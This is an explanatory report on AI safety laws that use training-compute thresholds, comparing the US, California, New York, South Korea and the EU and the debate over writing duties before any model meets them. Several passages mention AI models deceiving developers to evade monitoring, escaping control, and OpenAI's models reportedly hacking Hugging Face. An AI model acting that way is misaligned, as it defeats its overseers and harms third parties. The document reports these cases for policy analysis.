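# AI safety laws whose compute threshold sits above every existing model

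## How a legal duty can exist with no model to apply to

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and created safety duties for developers of very powerful AI models. Jie reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) that the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the conditions for those duties.

One of the Korean conditions is that training the model took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Other lawmakers have picked the same number. The first example in force was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, but signed a second, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (SB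 53), in September 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

The trigger of a duty is everything that must be true before the duty applies, and the threshold is the number inside the trigger. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reports that in Korea, a system above the threshold must also use state-of-the-art technology and raise a concern of broad, serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights before the duty applies. A developer could therefore train a model past 10^26 without coming under the duty. For the same reason, the government's view in January 2026 does not prove that every model was then below the threshold.

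A duty is dormant when it is in force as law but no existing model meets its trigger.

### What training compute measures

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted repeatedly during training as the model processes data. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of the arithmetic this requires, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model.

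A compute threshold is set in FLOP, the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Real training runs use only part of that capacity because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts typical use in large runs at 30 to 50 percent of the peak. At 40 percent, a developer would need a little over 100,000 A100s running for ninety days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

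Lawmakers care about training compute because it helps predict what the finished model will be able to do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which is the error in its predictions. Using more compute to train a model with more parameters on more data lowers the loss along a fairly smooth curve. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, but that performance improves less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, for example, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A more capable model can also pose more risk, because people can misuse it for worse things and more people will rely on it. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but concede that none of these links is tight and that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

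Heim and Koessler accept training compute as a crude proxy mostly because it is known early. A developer about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run works out beforehand how much compute it will take. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and a tenth of that for 10^25, though they admit the price they use is optimistic, and they leave out staff and experiments. A regulator who knows in advance how much compute a run will use can require good security during training, when a thief could already steal the model. Tests of dangerous capabilities come later, because they require a model to test.

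Training compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm how much chip time a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Because large training runs are expensive, the threshold automatically excludes small firms. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts this as an advantage for competition.

Heim and Koessler want the threshold to work only as a first filter. A developer that crossed it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would mostly determine which safeguards the developer needs. European law already treats large websites in roughly this way, requiring a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it poses to society, whatever they are.

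### How a model gets to 10^26

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Running a token through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. If the developer goes through the same data several times, the result has to be multiplied by the number of passes.

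Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training text, which it sees once:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is close enough to 10^26 operations for most purposes, but it is one percent short, and SB 53 covers only models above 10^26. The formula counts only the main training run, known as pre-training, so whether the law covers this model depends on what the developer does afterward.

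Developers usually fine-tune a model on narrower data after pre-training. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Generating those attempts takes compute that the formula leaves out. The California Legislature included fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" in the total. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent to pre-training compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. An extra 1 percent would bring the example to 9.999 × 10^25, still just under the threshold, while an extra 14 percent would bring it to 1.13 × 10^26, which is over.

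Heim and Koessler prefer that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because the rest of training used so little and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and would have to recount each time. The first reason holds only while the rest of training uses little compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes companies shifting from ever-larger pre-training to "reasoning" at inference time, where the model does more computation while it answers a question. This compute is not part of any training total, however broadly a legislature defines training.

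Synthetic data, which is training material produced by another AI model, also complicates the count. The formula includes the compute used to train on this data but not the compute used to generate it. A recital in the EU's AI Act adds the generation compute to the total, while the definition in SB 53 does not mention it. The same model can therefore have one training total under EU law and another under California law, and *The role of compute thresholds* notes that no agreed standard of measurement exists to resolve the difference.

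A "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses only some of its parameters at a time. Epoch AI counts only these active parameters in the formula. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 500 billion for each token would therefore come out at the same 9.9 × 10^25 as the example above. Counting all two trillion would give a figure four times too high.

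When a model's parameter and token counts are not public, outsiders have to estimate its training compute from reports about chips and training time, or from the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how uncertain they are. Its best grade means that the true value probably lies within a factor of three either way, the middle grade within a factor of ten, and the lowest within a factor of about thirty. Its figure for GPT-4 has the lowest grade. A middle-grade estimate of exactly 10^26 could mean a model that only just reaches the European threshold or one ten times over the Californian threshold. The developer can know whether its model meets a compute threshold when nobody outside the company can, so people may reasonably disagree about whether a particular duty is dormant.

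### Triggers that do not count FLOP

A compute trigger is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Lawmakers have two main alternatives, which differ in how easily they can create a duty that applies to no model.

A capability trigger depends on what tests show a model can do. It is closer to lawmakers' concerns than a compute threshold, but harder to administer because the tests are expensive, go out of date and come after training. It can also apply to no model if it specifies an ability that none yet has. The EU avoids this with a relative definition. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models rather than a fixed figure. Some model is always the most advanced, so the definition always covers at least one. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model trained with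 more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise.

An entity trigger depends on a characteristic of the developer, such as its revenue or research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A duty with an entity trigger would be dormant only if the legislature set the size threshold too high for any AI developer to meet, which is hard to do by accident.

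Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recommends regulating in two stages. Authorities would use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which to restrict. The testing duty could then apply to a dozen models while the restrictions applied to none.

### Dormant on which date

A claim that a law regulates nothing should include a date, because the duty may apply to no model when the legislature passes the law but apply to some when the law takes effect, or later. According to Heim and Koessler's figures, the compute used in notable training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010. At that pace, if a law takes effect a year after the vote, notable models will by then be trained with about four times as much compute as those the legislators had in mind.

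The relevant date depends on the argument. The claim that legislators acted ahead of the danger concerns the date of the vote. The claim that companies had time to prepare concerns the period after the vote while the duty was dormant. The claim that the law does nothing concerns the present, so the Korean government's remark of January 2026, which was about the start date, cannot support it alone. Two American measures need separate treatment. SB 1047 never became law, so its duties were never strictly dormant, but the fight over the bill is still evidence of how developers react to the prospect of such duties. The executive order's duties were in force for a time but no longer are.

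### Duties on a model and duties on its developer

The compute threshold in SB 53 applies to models, but much of what the law requires falls on companies. The legislature defined a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained one or has started to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

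Some of the duties apply to a particular model. Before or when a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. If a critical safety incident involves one of a developer's frontier models, the developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

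Other duties apply to a company because it has such a model. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework and review it every year. It must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its frontier models internally. No frontier developer, large or small, may retaliate against covered employees who report certain dangers.

Suppose a large company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a year later releases another trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The company remains a frontier developer, and still needs its framework, because it "has trained" a frontier model and the definition has no time limit. The second model is not a frontier model, so the Act requires no report when the company releases it. If that model causes a serious incident, the company is "encouraged, but not required" to report the incident.

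The company duties can also apply during training, before the model passes the threshold, because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun a training run and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The release report is not required until a model is ready for release.

### What would have to be true for such a law to work

Three matters of fact bear on whether it makes sense to write a duty before any model meets its trigger.

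First, developers may write safety plans and hire testers because they expect the duty to apply to them, in which case the law has effects before it covers any model. But it has few such effects if they wait until they cross the threshold or would have done the same work without any law.

A developer might also avoid the duty by stopping a training run just below the threshold. The 9.9 × 10^25 model in the example would be such a case if its developer had stopped there on purpose. If enough developers did this, an unusual number of models would cluster just below the threshold, a pattern called bunching. Developers might instead shift their effort to kinds of compute that the law does not count.

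The third is staleness, or how long a fixed threshold keeps matching the models lawmakers had in mind. As training compute grows, more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable. But efficiency gains let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a model as dangerous as the ones that worried lawmakers can fall below it.

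## Which laws set their threshold above existing models

President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047 both set a threshold of 10^26 operations when the largest known general-purpose models had used at most about half that many. By the time California enacted SB 53 with the same threshold in September 2025, at least two models had exceeded it, according to outside estimates. South Korea's legislature passed its AI law before the science ministry had chosen a threshold.

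The compute figures in this section are Epoch AI's estimates, except where a developer gave its own.

### The executive order of 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2 he directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing powerful general-purpose models or intended to. Until the department wrote a technical definition, this reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of proteins or DNA, had a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, presumably because they are much smaller but might help someone design a pathogen.

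A company with a model above the threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected the work from theft, who held the model's parameters, and the results of any red-team tests, in which people try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nobody had to pass a test or get permission before training or releasing a model.

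The largest model known in October 2023 was GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the general threshold was nearly five times as high. But the GPT-4 figure is one of Epoch AI's least certain estimates, with a likely range from about 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. Probably no general-purpose model had passed 10^26 FLOP by then, though the public evidence does not prove it.

The biological threshold, by contrast, was already below an existing model when the order was signed. xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model that its developers had described in a paper months earlier, had used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the limit, although a Chinese developer was very unlikely to report to the US government. The other threshold in the same clause was probably above every model that existed at the time.

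The White House announced in January 2024 that the Department of Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. At least two American companies appear to have met the reporting conditions during those twelve months. EvolutionaryScale published a protein model called ESM3 in June 2024 and gave its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times the biological threshold.

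The other company is xAI, which released Grok 3 in February 2025, four weeks after the revocation. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took several times 10^26 FLOP. The order covered "ongoing or planned" training as well as finished models, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announced in early January 2025 that Grok 3's pre-training was complete. If the estimate is roughly right, xAI did most of a reportable training run while the order was in force. The department did not publish what companies sent it, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company reported.

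### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

SB 1047, which the legislature passed at the end of August 2024, would have required a developer to write a safety protocol before training began, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have banned the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon.

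These duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost condition might have been the harder one to meet. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, so a run would have reached $100 million only at about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. As computing got cheaper, it would have taken even more compute to reach $100 million.

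When SB 1047 passed, its threshold of 10^26 operations was above every known model, but only by a factor of two, and training compute was growing about fourfold a year. The largest known model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations. Meta had published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 a month earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them.

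Newsom then convened a group of experts, and their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a September hearing. To win over opponents, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

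An earlier version of the bill covered some models below the compute threshold, but another of those amendments excluded them all. In the enacted text, the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in full.

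The law applies to "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A frontier model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escape the control of its developer or user.

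A large developer must explain in its published framework how it tests for such risks, at what point a capability counts as dangerous, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of the model. But the legislature set no standard that these practices must meet. The developer writes its own rules and breaks the law if it does not follow them.

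The 15-day reporting duty covers "critical safety incidents". Most of the listed kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a catastrophic risk that materialized or a death or injury resulting from the theft of a model's parameters. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. These definitions became relevant in 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

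SB 53 probably covered existing models from the start. xAI had released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is above the law's threshold. The legislature also seems to have had existing developers in mind. It found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported enough, and a mandatory version would have done little about that unless it covered those companies. SB 53 uses the same threshold as the executive order, but training compute had grown for two years since then, so when the law took effect on 1 January 2026, it applied to existing companies and to models they had already trained.

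### New York, Illinois and Australia

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a 10^26 threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The main difference is that developers must report serious safety incidents faster, within 72 hours. 김 reported in November 2026 that the state had begun registering the companies covered by the law, which takes effect in 2027. Grok 4 had been on the market for five months when Hochul signed the act, so this threshold was not above every existing model either.

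Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes it as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, like the laws in the other two states. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate to require independent assessments and incident reports, but it has not yet decided which models the requirements will cover.

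### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 and left the threshold to a decree. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* dates that decree to 21 January 2026, the day before it and the Act took effect. Companies had earlier notice of the number because the Ministry of Science and ICT presented a draft in September 2025. Asia Business Daily reported in *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* that the ministry took 10^26 from a US national security memorandum, and that this threshold was more lenient than the European one. Biden's executive order, which used the same number, had been revoked eight months before the draft.

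Summaries of the Korean rule disagree because it changed between drafts. The law firm Cooley, working from the notice of the draft decree, gave 10^26 operations as the only test. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a separate draft notice that added risk-based criteria. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) traces the final version to Article 32 of the Act and Article 24 of the decree. That version has three conditions: the compute threshold, state-of-the-art technology, and likely broad and serious effects.

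The duties that apply under those conditions are heavier than California's. Eichen describes them in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, drawing on the decree and the ministry's non-binding guidelines. A developer must run a risk management programme throughout the model's life and update its risk assessments every quarter. The assessors must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. After a serious incident, the developer has 24 hours to report it to the ministry, seven days to describe its initial response and 15 days to report how it resolved the matter.

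The duties fall on whoever trained the model. A company that offers someone else's model to the public takes them on only if it substantially modifies the model, for instance with fine-tuning that changes its risks. Large foreign companies with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative, whose tasks include submitting the safety results.

The penalties are small. The ministry can order a company to correct or stop a violation, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which Jie converts to about $20,300. A developer whose model met all three conditions today would be under a legal duty, but fines are suspended for a grace period of at least a year, so it would face none before January 2027. In September 2025 the ministry still planned to investigate and issue corrective orders during the grace period, but by early 2026 it had limited investigations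 to very exceptional cases such as loss of life.

The EU's duties for its most powerful general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and SB 53 had been in force for three weeks. That makes it hard to accept officials' claim, reported by Jie, that the Act's safety duties were the first in the world. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible, made a more modest case for the Act: "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going."

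### Why the ministry found no model that qualified

According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry said in September 2025 that no model in Korea or abroad had reached 10^26 operations, although it expected some to do so soon. In January 2026 the ministry made the slightly different claim that no model met the criteria. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 3 and Grok 4 contradict the September claim and cast some doubt on the January one.

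The figures could be wrong, since xAI has not published a total for either model. But they would have to be wrong by a wide margin. xAI had said that it trained Grok 3 on a cluster of at least 100,000 H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and at 40 percent of that speed the cluster reaches 10^26 in:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

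Training runs for the largest models usually last longer than a month, and a company that had built one of the world's largest clusters is unlikely to have used it for a shorter run.

Perhaps the ministry counted only totals that developers had confirmed. Since most leading companies keep theirs secret, it could have found no model above 10^26 without disputing anyone's calculations. This would fit the September statement, which was about compute alone. The January conclusion could also rest on the final decree's other conditions. It would be odd to deny that the most advanced models use state-of-the-art technology, so that explanation depends on the remaining condition, the likelihood of broad and serious effects.

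The ministry may read such language narrowly. The Act has a separate category of "high-impact" AI, for systems with a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights in areas such as energy, health care and lending. Jie reported that the government saw no service in Korea that belonged in this category either, because it had fully automated systems in mind. Eichen explains that under the guidelines, a system generally falls outside the category if a person with proper authority reviews its output and makes the decision. Officials could similarly reason that a chatbot's effects depend on what people do with it.

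Neither Jie nor Asia Business Daily reports any reasoning from the ministry, so both explanations are guesses. If the obstacle was missing data, the duty would begin to apply once a developer disclosed a large enough training run. If the ministry read "serious effects" narrowly, a model could use a hundred times more compute and still be exempt, so the Korean duty would not really depend on its compute threshold.

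The three conditions were still the same in November 2026, according to 김. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes an August 2026 bill that would take another route by letting the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that current law does too little about high-risk models, which suggests they did not expect much from Article 32.

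### The European Union's lower threshold

The EU already has a power of that kind, and its threshold was below some existing models from the start. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. When EU governments gave the Act final approval in May 2024, GPT-4 was at about twice the threshold and Gemini Ultra at about five times. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 has a wide margin of error, so that model alone leaves room for doubt. Meta removed most of the remaining doubt in July 2024, days before the Act entered into force, when it published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1.

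A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks providers to estimate the total compute before they start the main pre-training run. A company that planned a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore have to notify the Commission while the model was still untrained.

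With its notification, the provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A very large model that only translates between languages might be a candidate. The provider has to make the case, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model counts as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission can presume that a model has a large impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision, but only if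 it has new reasons.

California's SB 53 has neither mechanism. It classifies a model as a frontier model if training used more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous the model proves to be or whether its developer can show that it is harmless. A mistake in the EU's threshold does less damage because the threshold determines whether the developer or the regulator must first make a case. However, a European developer below the threshold cannot be certain that it is exempt.

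Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the facilities that house it from cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

### The measures side by side

The compute figures for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates. Korea has two entries for the largest known run because its legislature and its ministry acted more than a year apart.

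| Measure | Threshold and other conditions | Main duties | Largest known general-purpose model at adoption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Above 10^26; above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and red-team results | GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (May 2024) | Presumption above 10^25, which the provider can rebut; Commission can designate models below it | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Gemini Ultra, about 5 × 10^25 | Duties in force since August 2025 |
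| California SB 1047 (August 2024) | Above 10^26 and training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit | Gemini Ultra, about 5 × 10^25 | Never became law; Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Above 10^26; heavier duties if revenue is above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and release reports, report incidents within 15 days | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
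| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | Above 10^26, with a $500 million revenue test | Publish a safety policy and model reports, report incidents within 72 hours | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | Takes effect in 2027; registration has begun |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (December 2024) and decree (January 2026) | At least 10^26, state-of-the-art technology, and likely broad and serious effects | Manage risks for the model's whole life, report incidents within 24 hours | Act: Gemini Ultra, about 5 × 10^25. Decree: Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | In force since January 2026; no fines until at least January 2027 |

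## The case for writing the duty before any model meets it

Supporters of writing these duties early argue that a legislature takes years to agree on a safety law, while a developer can train a much more capable model in months, so lawmakers who wait for a dangerous model will not have a law ready when it arrives. They also argue that a duty imposes little burden while no model meets the threshold, that a high threshold spares small firms and researchers, and that publishing the threshold lets large developers plan.

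### Legislating takes longer than training

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. After Newsom vetoed it, Wiener began again with SB 53 in January 2025, and that law took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill. If training compute grows fourfold a year, over 23 months it grows by a factor of:

4^(23/12) ≈ 14

The estimated compute of actual models grew slightly more slowly, about tenfold from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4, the largest known models at the two dates. If lawmakers had set a threshold at ten times Gemini Ultra's compute, Grok 4 would have just reached it.

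In 2024 eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom against SB 1047, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Two years later, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the critics had been wrong. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, compared the matter to national security, where "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do". Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna still wanted Congress, rather than the states, to regulate AI.

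A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by two years. The gain looks more like one year based on dates alone, since a California bill signed in September normally takes effect the following January. The veto has delayed outside audits for longer, because SB 53 does not require them.

The experts whom Newsom convened after the veto rejected the idea that lawmakers must wait for harm. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also counted predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence. They warned that early choices about a technology tend to persist, as they did with the internet. This persistence is a reason to act early, but it also makes early mistakes more harmful. Biden's order is no longer in force, but its 10^26 threshold has reappeared in California, New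 York and South Korea.

Lawmakers who act early must also guess what kind of event to cover. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, but a state official testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The reason the law did not cover the incident matters more to the case for acting early than how many years the legislature saved.

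### If a model can do this, the developer must do that

A rule written before the models it covers exist has to be conditional. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of "if-then commitments" in 2023, describes their form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

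Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a malicious user through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model had this ability could release it only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice. The developer would also have to store the model where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal its parameters. A developer that could not do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

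Several companies had already voluntarily adopted rules of this kind. Under OpenAI's framework as it stood in 2024, the company would not release a model that still rated "high" for risk after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still rated "critical". Anthropic tied stricter security to a series of capability levels. Google DeepMind also named capability levels, but decided case by case which safeguards each would need.

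*From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists the usual parts of such a policy: the capabilities that call for more safety measures, a promise to test for them, the measures themselves, and a promise to pause if the company cannot carry them out. Sixteen companies promised similar policies at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes if-then commitments as a key part of company frameworks.

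A compute threshold in law has the same form but a cruder condition. It uses "if training took more than 10^26 operations" in place of "if the model can help build a weapon", because a developer can check the first condition before the model exists. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted governments to go further and write requirements that take effect automatically at capability milestones and relax if progress slows. They argued that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation".

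Karnofsky sees the conditional form as a compromise between people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Those who expect it soon get safeguards soon, while those who expect it much later or never think they are agreeing to little more than some tests. On this view, a duty that binds nobody today should be easy to pass into law.

In California, the weight of a bill's duties seems to have mattered more to opponents than whether any model yet met its trigger. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and it failed, although no known model met its trigger. SB 53, which had lighter duties, passed after models had probably crossed the same threshold. Two bills are thin evidence, but the result is not surprising, because a company that expected to cross the threshold within a year or two had no reason to disregard the duty.

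*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises a different doubt, about whether anyone will act when the condition is met. Suppose that in 2020 people had committed to pausing AI development if models showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done so, and development has continued. Nobody actually made that commitment, but companies could also carry on when the conditions in their real commitments are met. A statute is harder to ignore because the state can fine a company that breaks it. But governments can also withdraw duties, as Trump did with Biden's order.

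In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to train past a certain point until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He would define the point partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. The same figure would therefore mean different things at the two companies, a particular problem that a count of operations avoids.

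### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter, so they argue that crossing a threshold should mostly trigger cheap and provisional requirements. A developer might have to secure a model as a precaution, but could relax the security if tests showed the model was safe enough. They compare this approach to that of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether contaminants exceed some concentration and does a thorough ecological risk assessment only if they do.

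In 2024 they considered three thresholds. A threshold of 10^24 would cover models behind the frontier, 10^25 would cover the frontier itself, and 10^26 would cover only models larger than any then known. They thought it most important to include the largest models, because those might have capabilities that nobody had seen or could easily predict. But they wrote that a regulator should choose 10^26 only if it believes that no current model has worrying capabilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements.

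Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest regulators could allow a margin of about a factor of ten for techniques that developers have yet to invent. With that margin, a regulator who thought danger began at 10^26 with current techniques would set the threshold at 10^25, where the EU has it.

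So the filter argument supports having a compute threshold, but not a high one. If closer scrutiny takes little effort, missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than testing a harmless one, which favours a low threshold.

In autumn 2024, Transformer gave a reason for setting a higher threshold: to address "anticipated" risks, from abilities that no model has yet but that one may have soon. Leading models tended to arrive in waves with roughly equal capabilities and similar amounts of compute, as GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 did. A regulator could put the threshold between one wave and the next, test every model in the new wave, and raise the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous. This works if dangerous abilities appear first in the models with the most compute, and if somebody keeps moving the threshold as it becomes outdated.

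The California Legislature deliberately left smaller companies' models to later legislation. According to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* offers a reason for dealing with the frontier first: responsible developers there may have time to develop safety practices and defences before a dangerous capability spreads to cheaper models.

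But if the legislature plans to act once smaller models become dangerous, it will again start drafting only after the danger has appeared.

### Whom a high threshold spares

Transformer argues that without a compute threshold, regulators would have to demand expensive tests for dangerous capabilities in every new model. Developers would run thousands of these tests on models that were predictably harmless, and only the largest companies could afford to comply.

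David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has used similar reasoning against a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models now take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. It also reports his argument that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

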